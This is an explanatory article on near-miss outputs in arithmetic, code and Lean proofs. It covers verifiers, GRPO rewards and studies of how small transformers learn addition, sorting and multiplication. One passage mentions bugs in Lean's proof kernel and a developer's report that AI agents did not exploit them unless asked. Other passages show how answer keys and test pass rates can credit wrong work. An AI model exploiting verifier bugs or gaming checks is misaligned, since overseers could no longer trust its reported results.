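# Near-Miss Outputs as a Learning Stage on Tasks That Are Easy to Verify

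## What counts as a near miss, and how cheap checks work

A near miss is an output that fails a task's exact standard of correctness but is close to a correct output by some stated measure. Language models produce many near misses in arithmetic, computer code and formal proof, where a program can check whether an output is correct. It is harder to determine what near misses show about learning. A model that writes almost the right sum may be partway to learning addition, or it may have learned a shortcut that will never give exact answers.

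How close a wrong answer is depends on the measure. Suppose two models are asked for 853 + 887, which is 1740, and one answers 1738 while the other answers 1240. The first answer is closer in value, off by 2 rather than 500, but it has two wrong digits and the second has only one.

### Four measures of nearness

Numerical distance is the gap between the output and the right answer, and digits correct is the number of positions at which the two agree. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, distinguish these measures as "value space" and "digit space". For a true sum of 833, the errors 831 and 834 are close in value, while 633 and 823 are close in digits.

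Structural closeness means the right method with one wrong step. If someone adds 9,999 and 1 in columns but forgets the first carry, they get 9,990 instead of 10,000. That one slip makes the answer wrong by 10, but it makes four of the five digits wrong. The answer alone rarely shows whether an output is structurally close. Someone who adds 853 and 887 in columns, and whose only mistake is to take 3 + 7 as 8, gets 1,738 instead of 1,740 because they don't carry a 1 into the tens column. Someone else could reach 1,738 with a fair guess and no method. To tell these apart, somebody has to look at the working.

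The usual measure for computer programs is the share of tests passed, which is the number of correct outputs on K test inputs divided by K. This figure depends on the tests as much as on the program. For example, a program that adds each column correctly but drops every carry is right on 55 of the 100 pairs of one-digit numbers, but on only about 17% of random pairs of numbers from 0 to 999.

A program can also pass more tests than another while being structurally further from a correct solution. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a task of computing, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells. One program relied on dividing enormous integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another passed fewer because of a logical error, but Li and colleagues judge it the more useful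 starting point because the division approach can't lead to a correct solution.

### Four meanings of "stage"

The claim that near misses are a stage on the way to right answers can be read in at least four ways, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Meaning of "stage" | What changes between near miss and right answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training phase | One model's weights (its adjustable numbers), during a single training run | Outputs from successive checkpoints, the saved copies of that model |
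| Difference between models | The model itself: a weaker one against a stronger one | Scores of several finished models on the same questions |
| Intermediate result | The point reached inside one computation | Measurements of the network's internal activity |
| Repaired draft | The text of the answer, while the weights stay fixed | Successive drafts of the same answer |

Only checkpoints from training can establish that a model went through a stage of near misses. The same is true of grokking, a late and abrupt jump from failure to near-perfect performance on unseen examples. If a small model answers 1738 and a large one answers 1740, the large one may still have gone straight from nonsense to correct sums during training. A network might also form a rough estimate in its early layers and fix the exact digits in later ones every time, without ever outputting a near miss. A model that corrects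 its program after reading an error message has the same weights as before, so it may well write the same faulty draft if given the same problem afresh.

### What a verifier guarantees

A verifier is a program that decides whether an output is correct. Verifiers are useful because checking is often much less work than solving, as with a sudoku. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives an exception, which is that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the addition. If someone works out an answer key or writes test cases in advance, each later check takes almost no work.

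The essay lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: agreed standards, fast checks, checks that run in bulk, little noise, and a score that ranks many solutions to one problem. Most benchmarks lack the last property. The essay suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many questions. This ranks models, but it can't rank two wrong answers to the same question, such as 1738 and 1240.

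Checking a model's final answer against an answer key doesn't show how the model got there, and a wrong answer can sometimes match the key. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and its university partners, uses a set of mathematics problems whose answers are all integers, because software reads integers reliably. Where the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrites the question so that it asks for a + b + c. If the original answer is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, the new answer is 8. A model that wrongly arrives at (3 + √3)/2 would also answer 8 and be marked correct.

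Passing a test suite shows that a program behaves correctly only on the inputs tested. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes an AI system that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into the programming language Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any input under one gibibyte, at any compression level, returns the original data. That theorem covers far more cases than a test suite could, but it would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, so the tests are still needed.

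Lean, which de Moura created, is also a proof assistant. A person or a model writes a mathematical statement as code and then proves it with tactics, steps that each reduce the goal to simpler ones. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura reports that one kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Very large proofs need more computing power. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was too much for the author's own computer and required a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

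A successful check guarantees that the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean cannot establish that the statement is the one its author intended. Xena gives an example in two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement, although it would reject any attempted proof. The statement is a near miss because adding one condition would turn it into the real theorem. Current research also contains a different kind of gap. Of the 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

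The kernel is software too, and in August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on bugs that could have let false proofs through. Lean now comes with several independent kernels, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Joachim Breitner, who built one of them, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used Breitner's kernel to check it.

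Lean also returns error messages, not just a verdict on the proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses them to find the first failing tactic. This gives only a rough measure of structural closeness, because a tactic can be sound and still contribute nothing to finishing the proof.

### Learning from text and learning from a verifier

Most of a language model's training is next-token prediction. A token is a chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the true one more likely. The penalty at each position, called cross-entropy loss, is −log p, where p is the probability of the true token. If the model gives the "4" in 1740 a probability of one half, the penalty is log 2, about 0.69, whether the other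 half goes to the neighbouring "3" or to "9". *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) also notes that this loss treats all wrong numeric tokens equally.

Next-token training therefore gives a kind of partial credit by default, based more on matching digits than on closeness in value. In *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a target of 0.98, for which the answer 1.98 can receive a smaller penalty than 1.01, although 1.98 is off by 1 and 1.01 by only 0.03. Some models do not work digit by digit. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so when the target is one of these numbers, training penalizes a wrong answer of 173 as much as a wrong answer of 902.

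Reinforcement learning with a verifier scores whole answers instead. The model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, the verifier assigns each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO judges each rollout against the others in its group. If rollout i earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

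$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of rollouts and std is the standard deviation. Say a model attempts 853 + 887 eight times and gets it right twice, under a binary reward of 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. (The scale of the reward drops out. *DAPO* uses 1 and −1, and the advantages come out the same.)

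If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator 0. The denominator is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to it, and each advantage comes out as 0. The update multiplies each rollout's gradient, the change in weights that would make that rollout more likely, by its advantage, so this update is zero. The same happens when all eight answers are right. Some versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can still change the weights, but it contains no information about the sum.

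*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) extends this to groups in which most rollouts share a score, and describes their advantages as shrinking toward zero. That is too strong for the formula as written, because the squared advantages add up to the group size, G, unless every reward is equal. One right answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.87, so a single success gives the group a signal.

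On hard problems, that single success may take many attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of samples needed to get at least one success and one failure, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance of success. This is 100 samples when p is 1% and 1,000 when p is 0.1%. *DAPO* discards groups in which every attempt has the same result and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups, which does not help if the model never succeeds.

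Partial credit breaks the tie, but which answer it favors depends on the measure. Take a group of two rollouts, 1738 and 1240. Binary reward gives both 0, and the model learns nothing. A reward for digits correct gives 1240 an advantage of +1 and 1738 an advantage of −1. A reward for numerical closeness reverses the signs, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction. The pass-rate reward for programs, which is the share of tests passed, raises the same problem.

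Scoring a finished model involves a similar choice. Exact match, which counts an answer only if every part of it is correct, gives 1738 and 1240 the same zero, so a model can improve for a long time while its score stays flat. Partial credit would register the improvement, or some of it, at the risk of rewarding answers that are no use to anyone. Another common score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard estimate draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes

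$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one answer in 16 is correct, pass@1 is about 6% and pass@8 is 50%. Pass@8 still requires an exact match but allows more attempts. A high pass@8 with a low pass@1 shows that the model can produce right answers but does so unreliably, which is different from producing near misses every time.

### Heuristics and learned algorithms

Whether to trust a model on new inputs depends on how it gets its answers. A heuristic is a rule that gives right or nearly right answers on many inputs but doesn't work for all of them. A learned algorithm is a procedure inside the model that computes the right answer for every input it is meant to handle. When adding numbers, for example, a model that sums each column but ignores carries is using a heuristic, while one that also passes every carry along is using an algorithm.

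Neither near misses nor a perfect score on familiar inputs can show whether a model has learned a heuristic or a sound algorithm. A heuristic produces near misses by design, and a sound algorithm produces them whenever one of its steps misfires. Inputs unlike the ones in training give more telling evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that if somebody has internalised a general algorithm, we should expect it to produce appropriate behaviour on a new version of the task. A model may also have both. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) allows that many networks combine a general internal model with a collection of brittle heuristics, and the two would agree on most everyday inputs. For example, the carry-dropping program gives correct answers for 123 + 456, 210 + 305 and 44 + 55, because none of these sums needs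 a carry.

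## Addition learned from scratch: leading digits first

Researchers can check whether a model goes through a stage of near misses by training a small one from scratch on a single task and testing its checkpoints during training. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) did this for addition in *Shattered Compositionality*. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 10.6 million weights. They trained it on a million sums of four random numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Each digit is its own token, so the model writes its answer one digit at a time.

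People adding on paper start with the units column because each column may carry into the column to its left. The model learned in the opposite order. Its error rate fell first for the thousands digit of the answer, then for the hundreds, the tens, and finally the units.

The model writes the thousands digit first, but this doesn't seem to explain why it also learns that digit first. Zhao and colleagues trained other models to write answers in reverse, so that 1740 becomes 0471. These models still learned the units digit last, even though they wrote it first and needed only the last digits of the four numbers, with no carry, to work it out. They also took longer to learn the whole task than the model that wrote its answers in the usual order.

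The pattern is fairly robust. It survived two other shufflings of the answer's digits, reversed inputs, new random seeds, sums of only two numbers, and models of 20 million and 100 million weights. It also appeared in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights that had already trained on ordinary text. There were some exceptions. With two other ways of encoding where each token stands in the sequence, the model learned the higher digits in the usual order but still hadn't learned the units after two million steps. In a variant that lets earlier tokens draw on later ones, the units digit eventually overtook the tens. (When the task was multiplication by a single digit, learning ran inward from both ends.)

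### Errors that narrow around the true sum

If a model gets the leading digits right first, its wrong answers move numerically closer to the true sum. Zhao and colleagues plotted the difference between the true sum and the model's answer over three stretches of a run with reversed answers. The plots span −800 to 800 for steps 1,000 to 1,800, −100 to 100 for steps 8,000 to 12,000, and −20 to 20 for steps 60,000 to 64,000. In all three, the errors form a rough Gaussian around zero.

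In a blog post about the work, co-author Yiqiao Zhong compares the model to an approximation algorithm, which finds the rough size of the answer and then refines it. The bell curve of errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a model always gets the thousands digit right and guesses the other three at random, its errors peak at zero and tail off towards ±999, with a standard deviation of about 408. With two leading digits right, the errors stay within ±99, and with three right, within ±9. These distributions are triangular, but they look a lot like bell curves and narrow at roughly the rate that Zhao and colleagues found.

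A model that really estimates the size of the sum would also make errors that cross a digit boundary. It might answer 1998 when the sum is 2003, which is off by only 5 but has all four digits wrong. The error curves don't show how common such answers were, but the model clearly produced numerical near misses for most of its training. Halfway through, when a model gets two digits right and guesses the other two, it gives the exact sum only about 1% of the time.

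### Why the units digit comes last

Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero when X and Y are independent. They hypothesize that a model in training first learns the simplest statistical relationships in the data, whether or not these match the steps of the method taught in school.

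The thousands digit has such a link from the start, because the sum is likely to be larger if the first number begins with a 9 than if it begins with a 0. The thousands digit is also easy to guess, since it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a model that always wrote 1 would be right about 46% of the time.

For the lower digits of the answer, by contrast, knowing one of the two digits in a column doesn't help predict the output digit. If one digit is 7 and the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the last digit of their sum is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The same is true if the known digit is 2.

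This changes once the carry is known:

| Digit in the first number | Possible output digits if the column produces no carry | Possible output digits if it produces a carry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 0 or 1 |
| 7 | 7, 8 or 9 | 0 to 6 |

If there's no carry, a 7 rules out every output digit below 7, while a 2 rules out only 0 and 1. On average, the first digit now provides about 0.42 of the 3.32 bits needed to specify an output digit. With four numbers to add, the carry can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the link is weaker but still present.

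Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for sums of four numbers with independent, evenly distributed digits. The hundreds digit of an input number shares information with the answer's thousands digit, but no single input digit shares any information with the answer's hundreds, tens or units digit. Given any value of the carry out of a column, however, each input digit in that column shares information with the output digit below it.

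From this they derive the order of learning. The thousands digit of the answer is the carry out of the hundreds column, so a model that has learned to predict it has the carry it needs to start learning the hundreds digit. To get the hundreds digit exactly right, the model must also work out the carry from the tens column, which makes the tens digit learnable in turn. The model learns the units digit last.

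The model can't use the answer's digits in place of these carries. A 7 in the hundreds place, for instance, could result from any carry from the tens column, depending on the hundreds digits being added. The model would therefore need some internal representation of the carry. Zhao and colleagues did not look for one inside the network, but they estimated the mutual information between input digits and the model's predictions. For each digit, it rose to the level in the training data just as the loss fell sharply.

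The theorem considers only one input digit at a time. The four units digits together determine the units digit of the answer, so the information is in the data from the first step. The theorem doesn't prove that training can't find this joint rule directly. Only experiments support that claim.

### What happens without the leading digits

If the account is right, a model that can't learn the thousands digit should also fail on the lower digits. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The error on the other three digits stayed at about 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

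Random answers might just have disrupted the training. So the team ran a second test with correct, reversed answers, in which training ignored the model's prediction of the thousands digit. The lower digits stayed near 90% error for all 800,000 steps, whereas a standard run took about 60,000 steps to learn the task. They then interfered with other digits too:

| Order of the answer's digits | Change to the training | Effect on lower digits |
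|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Thousands digit random or ignored | Hundreds, tens and units stay near 90% error |
| Reversed | Hundreds digit ignored | Tens and units stay near 90% error |
| Reversed | Hundreds digit random | Tens error stays above 20%, and the model never learns the units |
| Reversed | Tens digit random | The model still learns the units |
| Normal | Thousands digit random | The model learns no lower digit |
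| Normal | Hundreds digit random | The model learns tens and units, but takes about five times as long |

Random units digits, by contrast, did not make the digits above them harder to learn. As the account predicts, learning a digit depends mainly on the digits to its left, but in two of these runs a model learned a lower digit even though the digit above it was random. This may be because other digits still contain some information about the carry. A carry out of the units column occasionally makes the tens column carry too, which changes the hundreds digit.

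The experiments don't show that a model must produce near misses before it can produce exact sums. In next-token training, the model learns from the correct answers in the data, not from its own attempts, so writing 1738 for 1740 can't itself help it learn. Learning to predict the leading digits does seem to help, and it produces near misses as a by-product.

Models can also learn the lower digits in other ways. Modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by q, is a useful comparison because the answer is like a units digit with no higher digits to learn from. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) reports that when the sums have many terms and the training data has no extra easy examples, even the training loss fails to fall within a practical amount of computing. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions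 and Loss Regularization* (2024) gets around this by adding training examples in which many of the terms are zero. If all the terms but one are zero, the answer is the remaining term, which gives the model a simple link between input and answer that ordinary examples lack. These models learn the easy sums first and the harder ones later, so they don't need to give nearly right answers to the hard sums before solving them.

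Written working can shorten the near-miss stage too. Zhao and colleagues trained models to split the sum into columns before answering, so the working for 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 starts with 100(3 + 1 + 3 + 9) and continues the same way for the tens and units. This cut training from about 60,000 steps to 10,000, though the model still learned the leading digits first. When the working also included each column's total, the model needed only 1,000 steps, and it learned the thousands digit first and the other three almost together. The near-miss stage therefore looks necessary for this kind of model on evenly distributed sums without working, but there is little reason to think it is for addition in general.

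### Conflicting results on digit order and reversed answers

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, had already found the same order in models that add two numbers and write the answer in reverse. They suggest instead that the models learn the hardest positions first. In their training data at least one number always has the full length, say four digits, so the model never sees a zero in both leading positions and has to generalize to shorter numbers. It is unclear why this difficulty would make the model learn a digit earlier. The explanation also doesn't account for the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose data include short numbers.

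Xu and colleagues also report in the same paper that the model learns the leading positions last. Both observations could be true if the leading digits start to improve early but become fully reliable late. They also find almost no correlation between the learning curves of different digits, and infer that the model can handle the positions independently. But two curves that fall at different times may be uncorrelated even if the first fall makes the second possible. The experiments with random and ignored digits are better evidence on this point because they are interventions.

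An earlier result fits this pattern less well. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The model again learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1, the fastest. But the units digit, which needs no carry, soon reached the lowest loss. In the middle columns, the model became good at adding the two digits before it became good at adding the carry, so a typical near miss there would be a digit one too low. The finished model still had high loss on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000, where a carry passes through several columns.

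So a model doesn't always learn the units digit last, even though the theorem's zero applies to it here too. This may be because two digits form only 100 combinations, which a model could learn one by one, while four digits form 10,000. But that can't fully explain it, because Zhao and colleagues found the usual order with two numbers too. Their network has six layers instead of one, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

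The slow learning with reversed answers also seems to contradict a well-known result. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of model to add two numbers of up to three digits. With answers in the normal order, accuracy levelled off at just over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it jumped to nearly 100% at around 2,500 examples. Their explanation is that a model writing the units first needs only two digits and a carry at each step, while a model writing the leading digit first has to use every digit at once.

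Lee and colleagues measured how many examples a model needs when examples are scarce, while Zhao and colleagues measured how many training steps it needs when a million examples are available. Lee and colleagues also balanced their data so that sums with zero, one, two and three carries were equally common, which violates the theorem's assumption that digits are evenly spread. It's quite possible that reversed answers reduce the number of examples needed on small balanced datasets but increase the number of steps needed on large random ones. Format can have large effects. In a multiplication experiment described in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), putting a space between digits raised exact match from 1% to 89%.

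The near-miss stage in addition mostly ends in exact answers, regardless of digit order. Zhao and colleagues took models that scored above 97% on ordinary sums and tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. The model that adds two numbers got 99.99% of these right, and the model that adds four got 95.17%. Zhong nonetheless concludes that transformers are "not rule learners" unless they train on carefully designed reasoning data.

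*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small models trained on data with extra edge cases, 29 of which exceeded 99.99% accuracy on problems of up to 13 digits. Researchers examined the models' internal activity and found an exact method that works from left to right and gradually settles which carries will occur. A model can evidently learn a valid algorithm from examples of sums and their answers, although the choice of examples may matter a great deal.

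### Partly learned rules that interfere

When the model learns addition, each digit it learns seems to help it learn the next. Zhao and colleagues also studied two tasks in which partly learned skills interfered with each other.

The first task is to read two four-digit numbers and write >, < or =. To see what the model had learned, the researchers tested it on pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 9157 and 1157. On pairs that differ in the thousands digit, the error rate fell, rose at around step 200, then fell and did not rise again. The researchers suggest that the model was starting to learn when to write "=". Three of the four digits in 9157 and 1157 match, so a half-learned rule that matching digits mean equality gives the wrong answer. The same temporary rise in errors appeared with other random seeds. A checkpoint from step 200 would look worse on this test than an earlier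 one, although the model had learned more.

The second task is to sort four numbers of three or four digits each. The model should compare lengths first and look at digits only to break ties. It learned about length early, then learned to compare the digits in all four positions more or less in parallel, but at first it combined these skills badly. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it tended to start its sorted list with a 2, as if 2774 were the smallest. The error on tests like this peaked at nearly 80% around step 150 and then declined. The model needed 130 steps to reach 80% accuracy on the first digit when every number had four digits, so that length didn't matter, and 310 steps when lengths varied.

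Another kind of error lasted to the end of training. When asked to sort 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, which are already in order, the model sometimes swapped the last digits of the middle two and gave 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999. This output is a near miss by two measures, since 14 of the 16 digits are correct and each wrong number is off by 7, but it includes two numbers that weren't in the list.

Such mixing errors occurred in 6.6% of cases where the second and fourth digits favour different numbers, as they do here, and in 3.6% of cases where they agree. None occurred in tests where the third digits differed. Perhaps the model loses its place while copying, because after writing the 8 in 658 it could continue from either of two 8s in the input.

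The choice of training data could hide much larger failures. When the numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 9999, most of them had four digits, and the model soon sorted new lists of the same kind perfectly, using a heuristic that failed on rarer lists. Its accuracy stayed below 10% on lists with one number of each length, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920.

Zhao and colleagues looked for similar errors in ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They took word problems that involve adding several items and lengthened them by up to six items. Accuracy fell in all ten models, and common mistakes included counting an item twice or leaving one out. These mistakes resemble the mixing errors in sorting, but the team does not claim that they have the same cause.

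### Learning the method before the small sums

A model that learns from written-out steps can produce a different kind of near miss. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a transformer with 86 million weights on GASING, an Indonesian method of teaching arithmetic that works from left to right. To add 478 and 256, a pupil starts with 4 + 2 = 6. Then 7 + 5 = 12, so the pupil writes 2 and raises the 6 to 7. Finally, 8 + 6 = 14, so the pupil writes 4 and raises the 2 to 3, which gives 734.

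The training data consisted of 90,000 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems with numbers of up to three digits and the working written out in Indonesian. This was less than 5% of all possible problems. The model learned only by next-token prediction, and Lumbantobing and Situngkir tested its checkpoints on 10,000 problems it had not seen.

Researchers checked whether the model's working already followed the method while it still got fewer than 10% of answers right. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier text, and they blocked attention between chosen steps of the working. Blocking a step that the method needed for the next one hurt the model's predictions more than blocking an irrelevant step, so the model had already learned which earlier results to use at each step. Its mistakes were mostly in small calculations, such as adding two single digits, and each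 mistake then passed through the later steps into the final answer.

As these small mistakes became rarer, accuracy climbed to about 60%, and ended above 80%. The correct digits also became easier to read from the network's internal activity before the model wrote them. Lumbantobing and Situngkir liken this to mental arithmetic, in which practice makes the answers to small sums come directly.

This model had the structure of the calculation in place while its answers were still mostly wrong. That is nearly the reverse of what happened without written working, where Zhao and colleagues' model got the rough size of the sum right long before it could do the units column. The wrong answers here need not be close in value. If the model follows every step for 478 + 256 but takes 4 + 2 to be 7, it will answer 834, which is off by 100. It isn't surprising that the method came first, since every training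 example spelled it out. The blocking test also measures only which steps depend on which, so a model could pass it without following the method in full.

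## Multi-digit multiplication: both ends right, the middle wrong

Small transformers learning addition mostly progress from near misses to exact sums, but when they learn to multiply two long numbers, the near-miss stage can last throughout training. Unlike the typical wrong sum, the typical wrong product has the right first and last digits and the wrong middle ones.

Take 4,827 × 3,916 = 18,902,532. The leading 18 follows from a rough estimate, since 4.8 × 3.9 is 18.72. The final 32 follows from the last two digits of each number, because 27 × 16 = 432. There is no such shortcut for the 2 in the thousands place. In long multiplication, four digit products fall in that column:

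$$7\times3 + 2\times9 + 8\times1 + 4\times6 = 71$$

The columns to the right add a carry of 11, which makes 82, so the digit is 2 and the 8 carries over. Computing that carry takes six more digit products, so this one digit depends on ten products and all eight input digits.

For the general rule, number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. The running total of column k is

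$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

and the output digit is the remainder after dividing $t_k$ by 10. The carry is never more than 1 when adding two numbers, but it reaches 35 when multiplying 9,999 by itself.

### A model that stops at 81% of the digits

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on about 81,000 products of two four-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order and no intermediate steps shown. The loss on the units, tens and leading digits fell to near zero almost at once, and the loss on the hundreds digit fell later. The model never learned the other four digits. In the end it got about 81% of digits right, or six to seven out of eight, but only about 1% of whole products. Both figures had levelled off after 13 passes through the data and were unchanged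 after 60.

The model wasn't just guessing the middle digits. If it had been perfect on four digits and guessed the other four at random, it would have scored about 55%.

A 12-layer transformer did no better. A much larger model might, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion weights levelled off at 95% accuracy.

The small network can do the task, since it solved all 1,000 test problems when Bai and colleagues trained it again with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. The training examples at first include working. For 12 × 34, the working gives 48, then 360, then their sum, 408. With each pass through the data, training removes eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remain. The finished model writes the product without showing any working, as the failed one does.

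Bai and colleagues then compared a successful network with a failed one of the same design. They changed single input digits and measured the effect on each output digit. In the successful network, the middle output digits responded to the input digits they depend on, but in the failed network some of these responses were missing. They also estimated each column's running total from the networks' internal activity, and the estimates were much more accurate for the successful network.

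The successful model spreads the calculation over its two layers, each of which has several attention units called heads. In the first layer, a head typically draws on two digits, one from each number, and stores a weighted sum of their representations at the current position. Later parts of the network can work out the digits' product from this sum. In the second layer, the heads collect the sums needed for the next output digit.

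The hundreds digit of 4,827 × 3,916, for example, depends on 8 × 6, 2 × 1 and 7 × 9. The average attention patterns over 1,000 problems suggest that the network stores the first pair when it reads the 6 of 3,916 and the other two when it reads the 9.

### What the auxiliary loss supplies

If the failed model lacks the running totals, training it to produce them should help. Bai and colleagues returned to ordinary training without working and added a second penalty, or auxiliary loss. At each output position, a simple linear formula reads an estimate $z_k$ of the running total from a second-layer attention head. Training then minimises

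$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} (z_k - t_k)^2$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-token loss and λ sets the weight of the new term, which they average over two heads. With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It still learned the units, tens and leading digits first, but then worked its way inwards.

In the example, ordinary training provides only the thousands digit, 2. That digit would be equally right for a total of 12, 72 or 172, so it doesn't reveal the 8 that is carried to the next column. The auxiliary loss provides the whole total, 82, and penalises an estimate of 80 less than one of 50. This is a kind of partial credit for an intermediate result rather than the answer. Partial credit for correct digits would probably have added little, because next-token training already scores each digit separately.

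### Is it a local optimum?

Bai and colleagues call the failure a local optimum, meaning a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, although a better setting exists further away. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so it can get stuck there. A better setting does exist here, because the same network solved the task after a different kind of training. The loss also stopped falling even though the middle digits were still wrong, and those were the only errors left.

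A flat loss curve can indicate either a true local optimum or a long plateau that training would eventually cross, as happens in grokking. Sixty passes through this dataset amount to about 5 million examples. Zhao and colleagues' addition model that wrote its answers in the normal order learned the units digit only after about 20 million.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports the same outcome in a longer run, in which a six-layer model saw about 26 million examples of four-digit multiplication and its middle digits never became reliable. In the same experiment, adding a space between digits was enough for three runs to reach 89%, 80% and 78% exact match, without intermediate steps or an auxiliary loss.

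One possible reason is that, without spaces, the network has to use the same position to represent the digit it has just written and to predict the next one. A space adds a position that doesn't have to represent a digit. But spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers trained the version without spaces only once.

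So the near-miss phase in multiplication may never end under one training set-up but end under another that differs only in format. A finding that a transformer "never learns" multiplication therefore applies only to the combination of network, data and format that was tested.

### A rival diagnosis

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that a middle digit of the product depends on input digits scattered across the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself.

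Wei's alternative is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by the same rule, based only on their own values and those of their neighbours. The numbers are in binary, and the grid starts with the product of every pair of bits. At each step the values move diagonally towards the first column, so the products for each column of the answer collect in one cell. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after dividing by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111, the column sums from right to left are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Carrying turns them into 100011, which is 35.

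A network with 321 weights learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. It then got every test problem right at every length up to 4,096 bits, where the product has 2,467 decimal digits. Bai and colleagues' models work only at the length they trained on, so this is a striking result. But Wei also changed the problem:

| | Bai and colleagues' failed model | Wei's automaton |
|---|---|---|
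| Number system | Decimal | Binary |
| Input | The digits of both numbers | A grid of all the bit products |
| Training target | The digits of the answer | The correct next state of the grid |
| Computation | Two layers for each output digit | About one step for each bit of the input numbers |

The grid already pairs the digits to be multiplied, so the automaton doesn't have to determine the pairs. This pairing is what the failed transformer didn't learn. Training on single steps also supplies every intermediate total, which is more help than the auxiliary loss provides.

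Wei trained five other networks, three of them transformers, in the same way on the same grid. All five learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat the step on longer numbers. The right layout is therefore not enough without a network built for local rules.

Wei's result refutes the idea that multiplication is inherently hard for neural networks because it links distant digits. The result is still consistent with the finding that a transformer trained only on questions and answers can get stuck, since Wei did not train one that way.

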